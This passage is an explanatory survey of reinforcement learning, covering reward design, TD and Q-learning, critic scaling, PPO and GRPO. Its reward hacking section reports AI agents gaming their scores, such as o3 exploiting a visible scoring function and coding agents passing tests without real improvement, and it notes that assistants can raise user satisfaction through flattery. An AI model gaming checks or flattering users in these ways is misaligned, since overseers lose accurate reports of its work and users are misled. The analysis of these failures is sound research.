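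Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that reward matters but object to making it a single number. Silver and colleagues suggest combining several objectives in a weighted sum. Suppose a self-driving car can make a trip in three ways. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and the third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third option always scores 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5, so no weighted sum will select the balanced option.

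The balanced option can still score best on a single number, such as the lower of the two totals. But that number isn't a sum of rewards for separate steps, so the car would have to keep track of both totals, much as the robot had to remember the front door. A rule that always puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties violates continuity, though putting a very large weight on safety approximates the rule.

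Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent a list of numbers, one for each objective. It could then learn about all the objectives at once, adapt quickly when priorities changed, and show which trade-off led to a bad decision. These advantages seem real, but an agent can take only one action at a time, so somebody still has to choose a rule for weighing the objectives when it acts. The list makes that rule easier to inspect and change.

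They also find the pebble example alarming because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They also doubt that a reward that exists in principle can always be built in practice. We can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, but this doesn't give an engineer a signal that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

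### Where rewards come from

Even in a toy problem, the obvious reward can be slightly wrong. Abel and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid where it sometimes slipped sideways, and they wanted it to be extremely cautious near a fire. The usual reward, +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for falling into the fire, produced almost the behaviour they wanted, while a reward calculated by their algorithm produced it exactly.

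Outside toy problems, nobody can list the acceptable policies for an algorithm, so designers rely on four main sources of reward:

| Source | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | a win or loss at Go | exact and almost free | defines success only within the game |
| Machine-checkable answer | a proof checker, or tests for a program | cheap, with no human judge | many tasks have no such check, and tests can miss errors |
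| Human rating | a person picks the better of two answers | covers almost any task | expensive, and limited by the rater's judgement |
| Measured outcome | resting heart rate, exam results | reflects what actually happened | often slow, noisy and incomplete |

Precise rewards tend to cover narrow tasks. The goal in Go is to win, so a program that maximises wins does exactly what its designers want. A proof checker provides nearly as good a reward, if someone has stated the theorem correctly. Software tests are weaker, because code can pass all of them and still fail on a case they leave out.

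Human ratings cover far more goals, but people can't rate millions of answers. Companies therefore usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that fitting the collected ratings well doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well once an agent starts to optimise for its predictions.

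Silver and Sutton favour grounded rewards, which are measured outcomes, and list dozens of candidates, from profit and energy consumption to carbon dioxide levels. Such signals are plentiful, but they can be hard to link to an agent's actions. A language tutor may give hundreds of explanations before one exam result arrives, and a person's heart rate may change because of an illness rather than a health assistant's advice. Few of these quantities are goals in themselves, either. A tutor can raise exam results by drilling likely questions without teaching much of the language.

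### A reward that users correct

The neural network that Silver and Sutton propose for combining these signals would calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. If w stands for the network's parameters, learning takes place on two levels:

- Lower level: the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the reward that w defines.
- Upper level: the system adjusts w so that the policy this produces gets better feedback from the user.

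Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter. The network might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the agent would learn which suggestions raise it. If the user then reported exhaustion, the network could give less weight to steps and more to sleep, and the agent would go on learning under the new reward. The user has to comment only occasionally, while the measurements provide a reward every day, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

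Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This supports adapting the reward, because one fixed formula for fitness may be wrong for some people, however carefully its designers choose it.

The proposal leaves the hardest problem unsolved at the upper level, since a user's satisfaction is only a stand-in for what is good for the user. An assistant can raise satisfaction with flattery or easy targets, and users can't report harms that they haven't noticed or that fall on other people. Feedback also arrives only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the damage is permanent. When a user is unhappy, the system has to work out whether the reward was wrong or the agent hadn't yet learned to maximise it.

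*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the growth of errors, but that each further round helps less. Silver and Sutton offer no experiment showing that their version of regular correction would do better.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For instance, an agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented this behavior in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large set of tasks. But on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually hacked the score in every run.

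Reward hacking by o3 was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suspects this was because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

More optimisation can make the problem worse, even if the scoring function stays the same. Suppose that an agent makes many attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest measured score, which is the attempt's true quality plus a random error of the same typical size. An average attempt has a true quality of 0. Now suppose also that one attempt in 1,000 hits on an exploit, which scores 10 but has a true quality of 0. The averages for the attempt that the agent keeps are:

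| Attempts | Measured score, no exploit | True quality, no exploit | Measured score, with exploit | True quality, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Without the exploit, searching harder improves true quality, but the gap between the measured score and true quality still doubles, because choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. With the exploit, the measured score rises faster and true quality falls. The agent has only a 1% chance of finding the exploit in 10 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising measured score combined with falling performance on an independent assessment as the practical sign of too much optimisation. Too much optimisation isn't the only form of reward hacking, since an exploit can also be there from the start.

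Real coding agents show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps, probably because they made most of the real improvements early and increasingly found exploits later. On one benchmark, three models hacked between about 70% and 84% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average gap. One countermeasure reduced the overall hacking rate on that benchmark from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

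Flaws in the reward are a problem for the claim that agents keep improving with more computation, because the extra computation also goes into searching for those flaws. Reward could rise smoothly with computation while the agent got worse at what people wanted, so evidence of improvement has to come from a measure that the agent did not train on.

Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of cheating helps a great deal at any given level of optimisation, but more optimisation can cancel the gain. If the exploit in the example turned up once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, an agent making 1,000 attempts would almost never find it, but one making 100,000 would again find it 63% of the time.

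## Value functions

Even a well-designed reward may arrive too late to guide an agent directly. A chess program that receives no reward until the game ends can use a value function to estimate how good its position is after ten moves. The main method for training value functions is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation.

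### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose that an agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. TD learning then changes the estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target is r + γV(s′). The whole bracket is the TD error, the gap between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap that one update closes.

Suppose the values in the three-cell corridor all start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent again walks right from A to the exit and updates each cell's value as it leaves that cell, but each value now moves only halfway to its target. V(C) reaches 0.5 on the first pass. On the second pass, the target for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) moves to 0.225. V(A) first changes on the third pass.

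| Pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the earlier example α was 1, so three passes were enough. But if rewards or moves were partly random, an agent with α = 1 would base each value estimate only on the latest outcome, while a smaller α would average over many passes.

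Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. The alternative is Monte Carlo learning, which updates values after the episode ends, using the actual return. In the corridor this is faster, since a single pass with α = 0.5 would bring the values to about 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5. But in a long game the return depends on every random event along the way, so it is a noisy target. TD learning can also combine experience from separate trips, which researchers call stitching. If an agent walked from A to B on one trip and from B to the exit on another, TD learning can learn that A is valuable, although no single trip led from A to the exit. Many agents compromise by adding up several real rewards before bootstrapping.

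### Q-learning

An agent without a world model needs a Q-function to choose its moves. Q-learning trains one with nearly the same rule, which Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, give as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where "max" picks the action a′ with the highest estimate in the next situation. Because of this, the agent learns what would happen if it acted as well as possible from the next step on, whatever it actually does. An agent that flips coins in the corridor would learn from the first rule that B is worth 0.52. From Q-learning it would still learn that moving right from B is worth 0.9 and moving left about 0.73. Learning about one policy from data that another policy collected is called off-policy learning, and it lets an agent keep training on a replay buffer full of its own old behaviour.

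Two programs made these methods famous. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used TD learning and self-play to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that came close to the best human backgammon players. Two decades later, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN minimises the average over stored steps of

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

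Here θ stands for the network's parameters and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, called the target network. Without the copy, every update to θ would also change the target that the network is trained to match.

A robot's motors can take any voltage in a range, so an agent can't compare every action to find the best one. Actor-critic methods train a separate policy network, the actor, to choose actions to which the Q-function, the critic, assigns high values. Most of the robot experiments below build on one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trains the actor to keep its behaviour varied.

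### How estimates can spiral out of control

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows that bootstrapping can go badly wrong, using a tiny example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. In the example, one situation leads to a second, which nearly always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both situations is 0. But the value function has only one parameter, w, and estimates the first situation's value as w and the second's as 2w.

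With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 again, the target in the first situation is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the estimate is w, so an update raises w to 1.4w. This also raises the estimate for the second situation, which raises the next target. After ten such updates w is 29 times as large, and after fifty it is about 20 million times as large.

An update in the second situation multiplies w by 0.8. An agent that learns from events in their natural order spends most of its time in that situation, so w shrinks to 0, as it should. With two updates in the second situation for each one in the first, w shrinks (1.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.90), but with only one it grows (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12).

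The explosion needs three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping: the target contains the agent's own estimate. If the target were the true return of 0, no update could push w further from 0.
- Function approximation: one parameter serves several situations. In a table with a separate entry for each, raising one value would leave the other alone.
- Off-policy data: the agent updates situations in different proportions from those in which its policy would meet them.

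According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the trouble arises because the target in bootstrapping methods moves as the agent learns, so these methods usually don't minimise any fixed quantity. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that most researchers responded for some time by working on linear value functions, which have better guarantees.

A target network slows the divergence in this example but doesn't stop it. While the copy stays fixed, w climbs towards 1.8 times the copied value, and each new copy raises that limit. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) analyses ways to make target networks prevent divergence, but only for linear value functions.

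DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which together can make value estimates diverge, yet it learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 of these games, with 336 combinations of settings for each game. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100, so any higher estimate had to be wrong. Plain Q-learning without a target network produced such estimates in 61% of runs. Some estimates passed a million, but they usually came back down, and none grew without limit.

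Plain Q-learning produced impossible values in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21% when it added up ten real rewards before bootstrapping. Correcting the bias that comes from taking the maximum also helped. If four actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error of typical size 1, the highest estimate will be about 1 too high on average, and bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier situations. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one network to pick the action and another to evaluate it, and it produced impossible values in only about 10% of runs.

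### Why larger networks failed, and what fixed them

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that plain Q-learning was less stable with larger networks, producing impossible values in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for small networks. They had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can keep situations apart, as a table does. The best scores still came from larger networks, so size was useful if the agent could avoid the instability.

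While language models grew to hundreds of layers, networks for simulated robots usually stayed at two to five. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that larger networks easily overfit to early data and then adapt poorly when the agent's behaviour and training targets change. This problem is much milder in supervised learning, where the correct answers don't change.

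In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents to find out how to scale up the critic. Their method, BRO, uses a critic with about 5 million parameters, about seven times the usual size for SAC. The network has residual connections, which add each block's input to its output so the block only has to learn a correction, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a standard scale. BRO also pulls the parameters towards zero, periodically resets the networks, and explores actions that might turn out better than expected.

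On simulated dog tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000, BRO's network scored 764 and a plain network in the same algorithm scored 167. The plain network's average value estimate was 120,000, an impossible figure, while BRO's was 58. But putting BRO's network into standard SAC gave weak results, so the architecture alone wasn't enough.

A BRO agent with 26 million parameters and one update per step clearly outperformed a small one with 15 updates per step, in a third of the time. Several of BRO's special techniques, including optimistic exploration, improved the smaller agents but not the largest. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since scale made some of the designers' techniques unnecessary. However, agents with about 5 million parameters already achieved most of the gain from size.

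Lee and colleagues went further with SimbaV2, which rescales the weights to length 1 after every update. In an ordinary network the weights can grow during training, so an update of a given size has less and less effect. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single number. It needed no resets, and on a set of hard humanoid tasks its score kept rising as the critic grew from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters, while the previous version's score had levelled off.

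SimbaV2 averaged 0.848 over 57 tasks with one update per step, 0.892 with two and 0.911 with eight. The last gain is smaller than the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that extra computation keeps helping. Some of these tasks have a maximum score, which may also limit the gain.

Results at other sizes are mixed. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) reports that gains from wider networks slow down beyond a certain size. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary critics with 33 million and 139 million parameters did much worse than smaller ones, and those without residual connections collapsed. Training only a changing subset of the connections helped. *TQL* (2026) found that as a critic built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, grew to 26 million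 parameters, its attention collapsed onto a few inputs. Keeping the attention spread out restored learning. The obstacles to scaling therefore seem to be engineering problems, but researchers have had to solve them again for new sizes and architectures.

### Values as categories

Another remedy is to train the critic by classification instead of regression. Critics usually predict a single number and are trained to minimize the squared error. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to give each bin a probability, as an image classifier does for each label. The value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

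Suppose the bins are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the target is 0.73. One method puts 70% of the probability on the bin at 0.7 and 30% on the bin at 0.8. The version that worked best, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability in a bell curve over about six bins.

Farebrother and colleagues trained single networks to play 63 variants of the Atari game Asteroids. Beyond a moderate size, larger networks did much worse with squared error and slightly better with HL-Gauss. On a fixed data set from 40 games, an 80-million-parameter network trained with HL-Gauss beat the best earlier result by about 45%. A 60-million-parameter transformer controlling a simulated robot arm reached a peak performance 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. The team also reports a large gain at chess, but that network copied values from the chess program Stockfish, so the result doesn't show that TD learning itself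 scales.

HL-Gauss seems to help mostly by coping better with noise. When Farebrother and colleagues removed the randomness from the Atari games, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well. Having the network output probabilities while still training it on squared error brought no gain.

### Predictable trade-offs

Once critics could grow without collapsing, researchers could ask whether their improvement follows a formula. Rybkin and colleagues fitted the number of environment steps D that an agent needs to reach a given return as

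D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where σ is the updates-to-data ratio, meaning the number of updates per environment step, and D_min, β and α are constants for the task (this α is not the learning rate). Suppose that D_min is 200,000, β is 800,000 and α is 1. With a fixed batch size, computation is proportional to the total number of updates:

| Updates per step | Steps needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
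| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 8 | 300,000 | 2,400,000 |
| 16 | 250,000 | 4,000,000 |

Increasing the number of updates from one to two saves 400,000 steps and requires 20% more computation, while increasing it from eight to sixteen saves only 50,000 steps and requires 67% more.

The formula works only if the other settings change with σ. More updates per step repeat the same stored data more often, which encourages overfitting, so the best batch size falls as σ rises. The best learning rate also falls, because many large updates can leave a network less able to fit later targets, which is called loss of plasticity. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate both follow power laws, so each shrinks by a constant factor every time σ doubles.

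They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with three algorithms. When they fitted the formulas without the two largest budgets, they could still predict good values of σ for those budgets. This is evidence of predictability, but over a modest range and with fairly small networks. They predicted the resources needed to reach a given return rather than the return, which they found too irregular to extrapolate, so we can't tell from their results how high performance can go.

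### Overfitting to poor targets

Fu and colleagues added model size to the analysis. They trained BRO and SimbaV2 agents with networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide, updates-to-data ratios from 1 to 8 and batches of 4 to 4,096 stored steps. They also set some steps aside to measure the critic's TD error on data it hadn't trained on.

For small networks, larger batches reduced error on the training data but often increased it on held-out data. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network has enough capacity to memorise its training data, because larger networks had lower errors on both kinds of data and could use much larger batches.

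One proposed explanation is that a small network has to use the same features for many situations. Fitting the targets in one batch therefore disturbs its estimates for other situations, and those estimates become the next targets. A larger batch makes each update more precise, but the update still moves the estimates in the wrong direction.

To test this, they trained a second, "passive" critic alongside the main one. The passive critic learned to match the main critic's targets but didn't influence them. When the main critic was small, passive critics of every size had a high error on held-out data. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. This suggests that small networks fail mainly because they produce poor targets, and less because they can't fit good ones. A larger main critic also trains a better actor, which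 collects different data, so that may explain part of the effect.

Fu and colleagues then extended the formula for the data an agent needs:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^p + (b/N)^q

Here N is the number of parameters, and a, b, p and q are constants fitted to the task. Computation per environment step grows with σ × N. For a given D, it is lowest when p × (a/σ)^p = q × (b/N)^q. If p and q are both 1, halving the data needed above the minimum takes twice as many updates per step and a network twice as large, for four times the computation per step. If p is 0.5 and q is still 1, it takes four times as many updates and eight times the computation.

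Using extra computation only for more updates required 26% more data on average than this rule, and using it only for larger networks required 11% more. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend enlarging the network and increasing the updates mildly. The best split varied from task to task, but many other splits did nearly as well. The formula's average error was 10% on the settings used to fit it and 18% on more extreme ones, which is accurate enough to plan an experiment but not to predict performance at a thousand times the scale.

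### Long tasks

Bootstrapping has another weakness that larger networks may not fix. Each estimate inherits the error of the next, discounted by γ, so if every target is too high by 0.01, the total error can reach 0.01/(1 − γ). That is 1 when γ = 0.99 and 10 when γ = 0.999, which an agent might need for a longer task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found such errors building up when agents learned from fixed data sets and bootstrapped after every step, and adjusting the training settings didn't solve the problem. The paper suggests that this may be a basic obstacle to scaling TD learning.

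Adding up ten real rewards before bootstrapping would cut the error in the first case from 1 to about 0.1. But shortening the task this way has risks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an agent learns only from short segments of a fixed data set, the best policy and a worse one can look identical, even with unlimited data.

### A thousand layers without bootstrapping

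The most dramatic results from larger networks come from a method that doesn't bootstrap. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach given goals without demonstrations or a designed reward. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns to identify which of hundreds of candidate states came later in the same trajectory. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic associates with reaching the goal.

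This partly answers LeCun's complaint that reward carries very little information. A correct choice among 512 candidates carries 9 bits, and every trajectory supplies many such choices. The critic is still a value function, because the discounted probability of reaching a goal is the expected return when the reward is given on arrival. But it learns from what actually happened later in the trajectory, as Monte Carlo methods do.

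Wang and colleagues increased the depth of the networks from 4 layers to 64, using residual connections and layer normalisation. They counted how many of the 1,000 steps in each episode the robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

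The last row shows a thousandfold gain, but the humanoid still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. Progress also came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault a wall in a U-shaped maze. Performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, although training took 134 hours instead of about 3. These jumps are evidence that more computation helps, but they make the gains harder to forecast.

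To see why depth helped, Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did far better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. This supports the idea that ability and useful experience grow together, and shows that a large network can't make up for poor data. Each run used at least 100 million steps, compared with 1 million in the main BRO and SimbaV2 experiments. Extra depth mostly failed to help on fixed data sets.

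The study is better evidence for value functions than for TD learning. On the same tasks, SAC and another TD method gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and the deep contrastive agents beat every alternative on 8 of the 10 tasks. But the contrastive critic, unlike those TD critics, learns by classification and doesn't bootstrap. Either difference could explain why it scales better.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested whether agents could combine pieces of experience to solve unfamiliar tasks, and found that larger critics helped both Monte Carlo and TD methods. C-learning, which bootstraps but also learns by classification, was among the methods that gained most. This suggests that bootstrapping may be less of an obstacle to scaling than squared error, though a fair test would change one of them at a time in very deep networks.

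Contrastive learning would not fully replace TD learning even if it performed better on that test. It estimates the chance of reaching a particular state, which suits tasks such as a robot crossing a maze. A TD critic can estimate the return for any reward that depends on the current state and action, including one that trades off speed, energy use and wear at every step.

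## Policies, with and without a value estimate

A value function rates situations, but an agent needs a policy to act. In most of the robot experiments above, the policy learned from a critic's estimates. A policy can also learn directly from returns, by making actions more likely when they turn out well. Several AI companies have trained language models this way without a critic, which raises the question of whether agents need a learned value function.

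### The policy gradient

Suppose that a network with parameters θ gives action a the probability π(a | s) in situation s. The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises the expected return J fastest:

∇J = average over episodes of the sum over steps of G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return of the episode, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every action in an episode in proportion to the return. If all returns are positive, every action is pushed up, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the actions with the highest returns become more likely and the others less likely.

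This works for any kind of action and any reward, because the formula uses only the size of the return. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that this is also why the estimates are so noisy. A return alone does not show how a slightly different action would have changed it.

Take an agent that chooses once between left, which brings a reward of 10, and right, which brings 11. It has one parameter, its preference for right, and currently picks each side half the time. In the usual set-up, ∇ log π is then +0.5 after a move right and −0.5 after a move left:

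| Choice | Reward | Gradient estimate | Estimate after subtracting 10.5 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 11 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| left | 10 | −5 | +0.25 |

The true gradient is 0.25. The raw estimates average 0.25, but each is at least 20 times too large and one has the wrong sign. Subtracting the average reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and these changes cancel out. Here the subtraction also removes all the noise, but in a longer task it would only reduce the noise.

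The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In the corridor, the coin-flipping agent's expected return from B is 0.52. If it moves right once and then goes back to flipping coins, its expected return is 0.66, so moving right has an advantage of +0.14 and moving left has an advantage of −0.14.

### Actor-critic learning and PPO

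Actor-critic methods learn the expectation. When the critic supplies V, the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is already an estimate of the advantage, and it is available after every step. But if the critic is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and more data from the same policy won't correct it. The agent could instead subtract V(s) from the actual return, which avoids that bias but is noisier, as in Monte Carlo learning. Generalized advantage estimation mixes the two by adding up TD errors (δ):

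A = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

When λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just the first TD error. When λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, so the advantage estimate is the actual return minus V(s).

The best-known actor-critic method for large networks is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO can reuse each batch of experience for several updates, which is risky because the batch came from an older version of the policy. It therefore computes ρ, the new probability of each action divided by the old one, and maximises the average of

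min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 12% brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, neither does lowering it below 8%. This discourages large changes to the policy based on a single batch.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

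In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. One network of 159 million parameters produced both the policy and the value estimate. OpenAI trained it by self-play with PPO for ten months, on batches of one to three million steps, using about 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs.

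By then, according to OpenAI, the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI attributes the agent's recovery from defeats in 2018 to eight times more training compute. This supports only the claim that more computation and experience improve performance on a fixed task. Even their effect is hard to isolate, because the engineers modified the agent or moved it to a new version of the game about every two weeks. They also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes, scripted some decisions by hand and added rewards for things like collecting resources.

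AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million human games of StarCraft II, and then versions of it competed in a league, according to Scientific American. In the preliminary version of January 2019, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by bit-tech. The final version had a separate network for each of the game's three races. It also had human-like limits on what it could see and how often it could act (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* places the final version above 99.8% of ranked players. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each learned both a value function and a policy, but neither used a world model.

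### GRPO

In a language model, each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. A critic is usually a second network about as large as the model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that adding a critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with the average result of several attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of each attempt is

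A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

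Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt contained a long, pointless detour, the tokens in the detour and in the step that solved the problem each get +1.73. If a failed attempt was correct until its last line, the tokens in the correct lines still get −0.58 each. These errors tend to average out because useful steps turn up more often in successful attempts, but this takes many attempts.

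GRPO still uses a kind of value estimate. The group mean of 0.25 estimates the value of the prompt, but the method calculates it afresh each time and then discards it. GRPO has no learned function that could estimate the chance of success halfway through an attempt.

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that even this is partly present in language model training. Training passes a signal backwards through the model's attention layers, from later tokens to earlier ones. In their analysis, this signal approximates how the expected return would change with the network's internal state, and does so better when the model is more certain of its next token. They used the theory to rank 20 pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model by how much each would gain from reinforcement learning, and their ranking had a correlation of about 0.60 with the actual one. But the task, copying one of four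 labels, took only a single token, so it couldn't test whether the signal assigns credit correctly over a long attempt.

### Where GRPO overtakes PPO

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers dropped critics after DeepSeek's R1 model did well with GRPO in 2025. To find out when that was a good decision, the researchers compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods updated the policy by the same rule but estimated advantages differently.

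| Setting | Policy | Longest attempt | Attempts per update | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: Pendulum, HalfCheetah | small network | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4 to 65,536 | 5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns | 128 to 2,048 | 1 |

In Pendulum, the agent uses one motor to swing up a pole and balance it. In HalfCheetah, it uses six motors to control a simulated runner. In the terminal tasks, a language model types commands into a computer, and hidden tests check the result.

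The number of attempts per update, or batch size, matters because a critic reduces noise but adds bias. Wei and colleagues describe each method by two numbers. Its alignment c measures how closely its average estimate points along the true gradient, with 1 for a perfect match, and its noise scale ν measures how much single estimates scatter. For a batch of B attempts, the expected match is roughly

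c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. The matches are then:

| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

A larger batch averages out noise, but it can't raise the match above c. PPO therefore does better than GRPO only up to a certain batch size, which is 1,500 in this example.

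The training runs mostly followed this pattern. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO was ahead of PPO or level with it, for three degrees of bootstrapping from the critic:

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | ahead from 256 | ahead from 1,024 | ahead from 1,024 |
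| Pendulum, 200 actions | ahead from 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | ahead from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | level from 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |
| Mathematics | ahead from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | not tested | level from 2,048 | level from 2,048 |

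Longer tasks generally favour the critic, because GRPO spreads one reward over more actions. As tasks lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Wei and colleagues measured this only in the control tasks, so it is a plausible but untested explanation of the language-model results.

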